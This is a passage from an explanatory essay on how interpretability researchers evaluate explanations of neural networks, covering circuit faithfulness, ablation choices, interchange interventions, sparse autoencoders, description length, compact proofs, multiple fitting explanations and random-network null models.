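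To test a circuit, researchers ablate (switch off) everything outside it and check whether the network still behaves the same way. The crudest method, zero ablation, sets a part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average output of earlier ones. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a part's output with its average over other sentences. They averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so an attention head that normally passes on "Mary" would pass on something closer to "a name", without indicating which.

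Activation patching replaces the output of one part of the network with the output that part had on a single other input. For example, a researcher could run the network on the sentence about Mary and John but give one head the output it had for a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. If the logit for "Mary" falls sharply, that head was carrying information about the names. Wang and colleagues used a finer version that changes only what selected later parts receive from the head. They started at the output, found the heads that copy names to it, and then looked for the heads that influence those.

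### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. One is faithfulness, which means that the circuit performs the task about as well as the whole network. To measure it, they ablated everything outside the circuit and found that 87 percent of the network's logit difference remained.

A circuit is complete if it contains all the parts the network uses for the task. A faithful circuit can be incomplete because networks contain spare parts. GPT-2 small has backup heads that start copying names only if the usual name-copying heads are ablated. A circuit that leaves out the backups will still give the right answers on ordinary sentences. But if the usual name-copying heads are ablated in both the network and the circuit, the network might keep a logit difference of 3 while the circuit drops to 0. To test completeness, researchers remove the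 same set of heads from both and check that their scores stay close. Ideally they would do this for every possible set, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they have to sample them or search for bad cases.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts. A head counts as relevant if there is some set of other heads whose removal makes it matter. Removing one head at a time can miss relevant heads, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone changes little.

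Wang and colleagues' circuit did much better on these tests than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the most demanding ones. The count of 26 heads also leaves out the network's MLP layers, its other main components, which transform the information at each word separately. Wang and colleagues didn't ablate these layers when testing the circuit, and the network cannot do the task if all of them after the first are switched off.

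### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated in the same way. They then tested Wang and colleagues' circuit with several methods. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when they patched in values from single sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every word instead of only those the circuit specifies. Some scores exceeded 100 percent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. Others were below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

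The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging across sentences. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100 percent of the average difference. But it recovers 75 percent on the first sentence and 200 percent on the second, and those percentages average 137.5. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely across sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score despite large errors that cancel.

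Some of this variation occurs because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a known program, so its true workings are not in doubt. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection matters only because it carries the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Patching in values from another text preserves this information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection is essential under that test.

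Earlier researchers used zero ablation to decide which connections belonged in the true circuit, but searched for it with three automatic methods based on patching. All three methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used patching for both steps, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

A researcher can therefore choose an ablation to suit her question. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for studying how GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next, and mean ablation for studying how it predicts which name. She still has other choices to make, such as when to average, so a faithfulness score means little unless she reports how she calculated it.

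### Overfitting the prompts

Researchers test a circuit on a limited set of prompts, the texts given to the network. The network's outputs contain no noise, but the choice of prompts depends partly on chance. If a researcher keeps the connections that affect the score most on those prompts, she will keep some only because of the particular prompts she happened to use.

The error bound given earlier for hypotheses with short descriptions shows how large this problem could be. Suppose she measures how often the circuit and the network choose different names. Specifying which 26 of 144 heads are in a circuit takes about 95 bits. With 600 prompts and 95 percent confidence, the true rate of disagreement is at most 24 percentage points above the observed rate. If she instead selects 5 percent of 30,000 connections, specifying them takes about 8,600 bits, and she would need about 1.2 million prompts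 to bring the margin down to 5 points.

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual overfitting may be much milder. Held-out prompts are an easier check. If she chooses the circuit first and then tests it on 200 new prompts, the margin is about 9 points, regardless of how many connections the circuit has.

Held-out prompts built from the same templates test a circuit only on the kind of sentence used to find it. Random folds in cross-validation have the same limitation. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a harder test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, writing variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two or a passive sentence instead of an active one. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 held-out prompts from that variant and on the held-out prompts from related variants.

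Across three networks, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the network read a list of objects in boxes and then had to name the object in a particular box. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The totals depend heavily on this task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. On a task of continuing repeated sequences, each circuit worked on the other variant in all nine pairs.

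Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. A circuit found for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and one found for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. But a single search on a mixture of both sets of prompts found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its connections came from the two separate circuits. Someone who treated the mixture as one task would have seen high scores, even on held-out prompts, and no sign that the network was using two mechanisms.

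Unlike Wang and colleagues, Rai and colleagues set the zero of their faithfulness scale at the score of a network with every connection ablated. Such a network may strongly favour the wrong answer. If the logit difference is 3 for the whole network, 1.5 for the circuit and −3 with everything ablated, the circuit scores 0.75 on Rai and colleagues' scale but only 50 percent on Wang and colleagues'.

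### Swapping intermediate results

A circuit identifies which parts of a network matter, but a researcher may also want to know what they compute. Suppose she thinks a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. To test this, she runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and records the activations she thinks hold the intermediate sum, 9. She then runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. If she is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

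An interchange intervention replaces an intermediate value computed for one input with the value computed for another, called the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps for which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output. It can reveal errors that ordinary testing misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right output for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each can be swapped for 16 pairs of input and source, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree on 6 of them, so the accuracy is 81.25 percent. If each input were paired only with itself, the swaps would change nothing and the score would reduce to ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out.

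Networks often spread one variable over many activations that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore extends the test by rotating the activations, swapping some of the rotated coordinates and rotating back. Researchers still use the resulting accuracy to measure faithfulness, as in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). But the theory doesn't specify which swaps to test, so the score depends on the inputs the researcher chooses. It also depends on how freely the researcher can search for a rotation, since with enough freedom even a random network can score well.

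### Activations as sums of dictionary items

Researchers who don't yet have an algorithm in mind can use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a well-known item that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. By increasing it, researchers at the AI company Anthropic made a chatbot bring the bridge into all its answers.

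The usual measure of fit is reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the sum of dictionary items. It weights errors in every direction equally, although a small error in one direction may change the network's output more than a large error in another. Researchers therefore also replace the original activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the network predicts the next word. For example, if the average loss rises from 3.0 to 3.1, the typical probability the network gives the correct word falls from about 5.0 to 4.5 percent.

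Two autoencoders can have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active items but preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with a pair of two-dimensional examples. The two reconstructions distort different coordinates by the same amount, so each is better for predicting quantities that depend on the coordinate it doesn't distort. Deshpande then trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small to preserve whatever a simple linear predictor could extract from the activations. This reduced the distortion of such predictions by about 11 percent without increasing reconstruction error, but the network did worse on the Mary-and-John task with these reconstructions than with ordinary ones. The right measure of fit therefore depends on how the reconstruction will be used.

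### Fewer active items or fewer bits

The most basic way to measure an explanation's simplicity is to count its parts, such as the heads in a circuit or the dictionary items active at one time. With sparse autoencoders, counting active items favours very large dictionaries, because one specialised item can often replace several general ones. An alternative is to count the bits needed to describe each set of activations.

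Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the two-part code described earlier. The sender first tells the receiver the dictionary. Then, for each set of activations, she states which items are active and how strongly. If an average of k items are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, this costs about

k × (B + log₂ D) bits

Suppose three autoencoders have the same reconstruction error and each strength takes 8 bits.

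| Dictionary items | Active items | Bits per active item | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (2¹⁴) | 40 | 8 + 14 = 22 | 880 |
| 65,536 (2¹⁶) | 32 | 8 + 16 = 24 | 768 |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 30 | 8 + 20 = 28 | 840 |

Each of the three dictionaries is the simplest by some reasonable measure. The largest has the fewest active items, the middle one has the shortest description, and the smallest has the fewest items to learn about. The middle one's description is the shortest unless each strength takes more than 44 bits to encode.

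The totals leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which matter less as the sender describes more activations. If each dictionary item is a list of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, the middle dictionary takes about 302 million more bits to send than the smallest. It saves 112 bits per set of activations, so it makes up the difference after about 2.7 million sets. Researchers commonly train autoencoders on many more than that.

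Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 1,405 bits for a real autoencoder on GPT-2 small with 25,000 items, 65 of them active. Sending the original 768 activations with the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead contain a separate item for every possible text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that only one would be active at a time. They give 13,993 bits for this, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the formula instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information and the other two methods lose none.

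They also trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those that had the same reconstruction error. The dictionary items looked like dots and fragments when the dictionary was small and many items were active, and like whole digits from the data when it was very large and few were active. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose items looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

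The two measures also differ on when to add a dictionary item for a combination of two existing items. Suppose "French" and "law" are each present in 10 percent of texts. An autoencoder could have one item for each, or three items for French only, law only and both.

| Texts with both | Active items on average, two items | Three items | Bits, two items | Three items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (unrelated) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
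| 8 percent (closely related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Adding an item for French law, which combines two topics, always reduces the number of active items, but it shortens the description only if the two topics often occur together. Description length seems the better guide here, since topics that only occasionally occur together don't need a separate concept for the combination.

A short description, such as a compressed file, can be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can interpret each item separately, so that the explanation of a sum of items is the sum of their explanations. But their evidence that the shortest description is the most interpretable comes only from images of digits and their own judgement of what the items look like.

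### The length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure fit and simplicity by using an explanation of a network to prove that the network is accurate. They trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

The longest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. The shorter proofs use an explanation of the network. The network's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The rest of the network has little effect.

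A proof of a network's accuracy has to assume that the parts the explanation leaves out behave in the worst possible way, because it can't assume they have no effect. An answer counts as correct only if it would still be correct in that worst case, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation leaves out something important, that minimum is low.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
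|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also approximate the attention scores by their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

Gross and colleagues prove that if one of the networks they study is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on others made from the same numbers. Checking only inputs with at most three different numbers takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Proofs that use more of the explanation take even less computation but give much weaker guarantees.

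The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network fully if the explanation were right. This count generally falls as the proofs get shorter, which Gross and colleagues take as a sign that short proofs need understanding. But the last proof takes more operations than the one above it, even though it leaves fewer dimensions unexplained. The table rounds both columns to the nearest power of two, so these differences may be small.

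Gross and colleagues also compared networks by applying the same kind of proof to each. The guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention scores followed the main pattern more closely. This suggests that the strength of the guarantee reflects how well the explanation describes the network, not only the proof's length.

The method becomes less useful when many small errors combine. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Approximating the final product causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each table first and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which could prevent the method from working on large networks.

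### Simple parts of the weights

Circuits, interchange interventions and sparse autoencoders all work with activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose dividing up the weights instead. Their method looks for components that together reproduce the network's weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input. If a network stored ten unrelated facts, an ideal result might be ten components, with only one needed to answer a question about a particular fact.

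Like the two-part code, the method aims for a short description, but it describes the network's mechanisms instead of its activations. A sparse autoencoder can represent the activations well without showing how the network computes them. The method's components have to account for that computation because they add up to the network's weights. Braun and colleagues had so far applied the method only to toy networks and reported difficulty scaling it up.

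In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use description length to compare explanations of any kind. They divide the description of a network's behaviour into the explanation and the corrections needed to recover the behaviour from it. Ordinarily one would choose the explanation with the smallest total length. They argue that this compromise between simplicity and fit is unnecessary for a network, because its behaviour is known exactly and contains no noise. A researcher should instead decide how much error she can accept and choose the simplest explanation within that limit.

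They apply the limit to every part the explanation covers, not only to the network's final output. Suppose a network classifies pictures by animal and by colour. The description "one part identifies the animal and another the colour" could match the network's outputs even if the same activations did both jobs. A description passes their test only if a researcher can use it to reconstruct what each part does.

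The length of an explanation depends on what its reader already knows, so some researchers instead use an upper limit on that length, calculated from the network's structure. They then try to rearrange the network into simpler parts without changing its behaviour. They also derive a condition under which a more compact structure is guaranteed to have a shorter explanation for a person. Which explanation is simplest still depends on how much error the researcher accepts. If she accepts an error of 10 percent, she might choose a two-step algorithm, but at 1 percent she might also need a long list of exceptions.

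### Ten virtues of an explanation

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think researchers should consider more than fit and simplicity. They were partly responding to two research teams that had published incompatible explanations of how small networks do the same arithmetic. They require an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace causes step by step and make testable predictions. They then compare the explanations that qualify by a longer list of virtues, taken from several philosophers of science.

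| Virtue | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives the observed data a high probability |
| Precision | Rules out many possible observations |
| Prior plausibility | Agrees with background knowledge |
| Unification | Connects observations that seemed separate |
| Consistency | Avoids contradicting itself |
| Simplicity | Uses few entities, a short description or a short program |
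| Fruitfulness | Predicts data that were not available when someone proposed it |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could turn out false |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse if someone makes small changes to it |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about networks |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. To make the last of these precise, they score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, minus its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises that score. For example, if a special rule for one type of sentence takes 12 bits to state and improves the fit by 3 bits, adding it lowers the score by 9, so it isn't worth adding. It would be worth adding if it improved the fit by 20 bits, because the score would then rise by 8.

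If complexity is measured in bits, this score is the negative of the two-part description length. An explanation is therefore hard to vary if no small edit would shorten the total description. This is a good way to discourage special rules, but a very poor explanation could also qualify if every small change made it worse and only a large one would improve it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current methods neglect several virtues. Researchers usually study circuits one task at a time, so they learn little about what different circuits have in common. Sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, because some active features hardly affect the network's output and their strengths can change almost freely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think proofs of accuracy do best overall, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

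Fruitfulness includes being useful for other tasks, where sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. Peng and colleagues cite a study of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In that study, classifiers that used dictionary items did no better than those that used the original activations. Peng and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

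### Is the simpler explanation of a network more likely to be true?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that the virtues, including simplicity, are reliable signs of truth. For simplicity, they cite Swinburne and give conspiracy theories as an example, since these can account for a wide range of facts but need many special assumptions to do so.

For networks, the claim that a simpler explanation is more likely to be true needs at least two qualifications. First, an explanation can be completely true and about as complex as possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe one, the "straightforward explanation", which lists every step of the network's computation. They reject it because it isn't illuminating, which is a good reason, but it doesn't make the explanation less likely to be true. Second, they make the claim only for explanations that are otherwise equal. The three dictionaries in the earlier example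 fit equally well, but each was the simplest by a different measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that measures of simplicity can disagree and that researchers haven't yet settled on one. Until researchers do, it is unclear which explanation the claim favours.

GPT-2 small's backup heads are a harder case. On ordinary sentences, a circuit without them may do as well as one that includes them, and it has fewer parts however they are counted. The smaller circuit might be a good description of what normally happens, but it is a worse description of the network, because it wrongly implies that removing the usual name-copying heads would stop the network from finding the right name. Someone who chose by simplicity would pick the wrong circuit and discover the mistake only by testing for completeness.

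The results of Gross and colleagues support a weaker claim, that a short proof is good evidence that an explanation captures real structure in the network only if the proof also gives a strong guarantee. The shortest proofs did not come from the most faithful explanations, because researchers shortened them by ignoring real details of the network. But among proofs of the same kind, more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. Similarly, a small circuit that matches the network on many new prompts and interventions is unlikely to do so by luck, because there are relatively few small circuits to choose from.

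Someone could also defend simplicity with a background fact, as Norton recommends. Mingard and colleagues found that the small networks they studied were strongly biased towards simple functions. This might lead a researcher to expect simple mechanisms, but a simple function can have a complicated implementation. For example, GPT-2 small uses at least seven kinds of attention head to follow the very short rule "output the name that occurs only once", including some that reduce the score of the right answer.

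## What if several explanations fit the same network?

An explanation of a network is identifiable if the available evidence would single it out from its rivals. Researchers can remove GPT-2 small's usual name-copying heads to decide whether its backup heads belong in a circuit. In other networks, many different explanations have passed every test researchers applied.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

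*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search exhaustively, because nobody can list all the possible explanations of a large language model. Its main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and makes no mistakes.

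Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler logical steps. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and answers "true" if the first check passes and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and answers "true" if either check passes. A researcher wants to know which algorithm the network uses and which units carry out each step.

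Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions researchers usually take. In one, they started from circuits: they ran every subset of the network's units and connections as a separate network and kept those that made no mistakes. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

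They started from two algorithms for computing XOR and tried matching the intermediate results to different groups of units. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm. Passing them all is less impressive than it sounds, because two true-or-false inputs allow only 16 swaps for each intermediate result.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. The circuit counts are too low because this experiment covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 percent of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

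Networks had fewer explanations as the number of logical functions they had to compute at once rose from one to four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity for each function. There was no clear change beyond four functions. Training the networks to a lower error made only a modest difference.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They made its final layers narrow enough to search, and found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. We can't infer from this how many explanations a language model has. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think that anyone who expects this should show why.

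### Which explanations really conflict?

Explanations can differ without conflicting, for example because one is more detailed. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare only explanations of the same behaviour that come from the same search strategy. They call two such explanations incompatible if the two describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

This definition seems too broad. For another XOR network, they tried 56 logical formulas and found that four fit. One is "at least one input is true, and not both are". Another is "it is not the case that both inputs are true or neither is". The unit that stands for "not both" in the first formula stands for "both" in the second, so the formulas differ only in whether a high activation means true or false. The other two formulas are related in the same way, and both include a redundant step. Someone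 who treated formulas that differ only in this way as the same algorithm would count two algorithms instead of four, and could reject the one with the redundant step as needlessly complicated.

A more serious conflict remains over where each formula is located in the network, because each fits in more than one place. Either of two units can stand for "at least one input is true". Someone who found only one of these matches might conclude that only one unit represents the formula, when a fuller explanation would mention both.

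Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts would leave fewer candidates, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that a researcher should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit. Like a small difference in BIC, one extra unit is weak evidence against an explanation, and counting parts differently might reverse the ranking.

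### When the map does the computing

An interchange intervention requires a map that translates between a network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate results. Researchers usually allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

Suppose one layer of a network stores only the two inputs, and the rest of the network computes XOR from them in a single step. A researcher proposes the algorithm "at least one, but not both". An unrestricted map can convert the layer's activations into the answers to two questions, whether at least one input is true and whether both are. The researcher then takes the answer to "at least one?" from the case where both inputs are true and inserts it into the case where neither is. The algorithm now has "at least one" true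 and "both" false, so its output should be "true". The map converts this combination into the activations for a single true input, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

Some swaps produce combinations that no input could produce, such as "both" without "at least one". The map can translate these into any activations that lead to the predicted output, so the network passes every test even though it never computes whether at least one input is true.

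Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, under a few assumptions. The possible inputs must be listable, even if the list is infinite. In every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and every possible output must have some activations that lead to it. The network must also have enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Real language models appear to satisfy these assumptions approximately.

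The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used small reversible neural networks as maps and compared them with linear maps. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the relevant information is easier to find in the earlier layers. But the neural-network maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80 percent on a network with random weights. One algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every map, probably because the maps were too small.

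They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and outputs the one that should come next. Only the larger models learned the task, but neural-network maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer map, the algorithm matched this model nearly perfectly throughout training, whereas with a linear map, the match improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

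These scores came from held-out sentences, so the maps had not just memorised the training sentences. A more likely explanation is that a complex map can learn the task itself and then steer the network to the right output. But when Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that did not appear in training, the scores were low. As with circuits, the failure showed up only when the held-out examples differed in kind from the training examples.

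A high score therefore means little unless the researcher also limits the map, and the limit needs its own justification. Allowing only linear maps makes sense if networks store information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that they sometimes don't, so a researcher who does this may miss a real mechanism. If she allows any map, she can find whatever algorithm she proposes. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these extremes. They are inclined to trust the linear results on the Mary-and-John task because those scores rose and fell with the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this formally.

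### The same dispute about probes

Researchers had already faced this problem with probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether each word is a noun. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations probably contain that information in an accessible form. A powerful probe could also succeed by computing the answer itself or by memorising which words are nouns.

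In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed using control tasks to check whether a probe is memorising labels rather than reading them from the network. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the probe to predict those labels too. The network would not have learned to represent arbitrary labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. If a probe got 97 percent of the real labels right and 92 percent of the arbitrary ones, its success would be weak evidence that the network represents the real labels. The evidence would be much stronger if the probe got only 60 percent of the arbitrary ones right.

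Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers measure description length instead of accuracy. In their prequential code, a probe predicts each new block of labels from the activations. If the property is easy to read from the activations, the probe soon predicts well and the later blocks take few bits. Two probes that end up equally accurate can have different description lengths if one needed many more examples to learn. Other researchers proposed reporting a probe's accuracy at each level of complexity, which leaves readers to decide how much complexity to accept.

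According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the matter. Even a good probe may detect information that the network doesn't use. Interventions were meant to solve this problem by showing that changing the information changes the output. But when researchers intervene through a complex map, it is again unclear how much the map itself contributes to the result.

### Random networks as a null model

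In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks can fail in similar ways, and demonstrates this with BERT, a language network, after replacing all its weights with random numbers.

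The experiment used 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Several patterns in the random network's activations correlated with the labels at the 5 percent significance level. Such correlations are expected after so many comparisons, and the usual corrections would remove them. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the labels better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. A random network's activations still carry information about which words it received, and a probe can learn that some words are common in negative reviews.

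A null model describes what results to expect if the claimed effect is absent. Guessing is a poor null model for a claim about what a network has learned, because a probe can beat guessing without any help from training. A random network with the same architecture is a better one. A researcher applies her method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

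If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

Probes trained to predict whether reviews were positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word when it enters the network.

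A researcher can also randomise only part of a network. In a test of whether a Pythia model represents where places are, *The Dead Salmons* kept the trained word representations and randomised the later layers. A probe could explain about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude from the word representations alone, and about 38 percent after they passed through all the random layers. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, which is good evidence that they add something. A researcher who compared them with guessing instead would have credited them with information that was already in the input.

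In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. A separate language model then described when each dictionary item was active, and used the description to predict whether highlighted words in new examples activated the item. The score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

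The trained and random versions had similar scores in many settings, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model after replacing each word's representation with new random numbers every time the word occurred. Its scores were close to chance, so the method does not give high scores to everything. Ordinary text may already contain easily described patterns that random layers preserve or even strengthen.

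The items themselves differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each item's activity was spread across different words. An item that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, which suggests that the items became more abstract. In random models it stayed lower, because many items responded to only one or a few words. A good average score for descriptions is therefore not evidence of learning, since random networks can have one too, but sparse autoencoders may still find things that networks have learned.

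### Testing circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for circuits, three of which set an ideal standard:

- Equivalence: across inputs, the circuit and the whole network should be about equally likely to outscore each other. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win between 40 and 60 percent of the time.
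- Independence: after someone removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the whole network's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that someone has added at random and that presumably does nothing.

They applied the tests to two circuits in networks compiled from known programs and to four that researchers had discovered in trained networks. One of the four, from GPT-2 small, chooses between two names. The others continue a repeated sequence, name the next variable in a program's documentation, and choose a year later than a given one.

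| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Program documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove many connections from the circuits that failed on minimality with little effect on faithfulness, including about 20 percent from the circuit for names and about half from the circuit for years. Passing a test means only that the data did not clearly contradict the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

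The other two tests compare a circuit with random circuits. One checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90 percent of them. With 100 random circuits and a 5 percent significance level, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass. The circuits for names and years were more faithful than random circuits that included 90 percent of the network, so their faithfulness is very unlikely to be due to luck.

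The remaining test is whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network. But when Shi and colleagues removed components by patching in activations from altered sentences, removing the circuit for names or the one for years did more damage than removing the entire network. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

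These comparisons help rule out luck, but they can't show that a circuit is the only good one. A circuit could beat all 100 random circuits even if thousands of equally faithful ones exist, because those may be too rare to appear in a random sample. Méloux and colleagues found so many perfect circuits because they searched exhaustively.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

*The Dead Salmons* divides these failures into four types, which need different remedies.

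| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on luck | Correlations between a random network and film reviews | More data, corrections for many comparisons, reports of uncertainty |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted form fits well | Linear maps for information stored non-linearly | Report the remaining error and permit other forms |
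| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The XOR networks | Permit fewer explanations or make more interventions |
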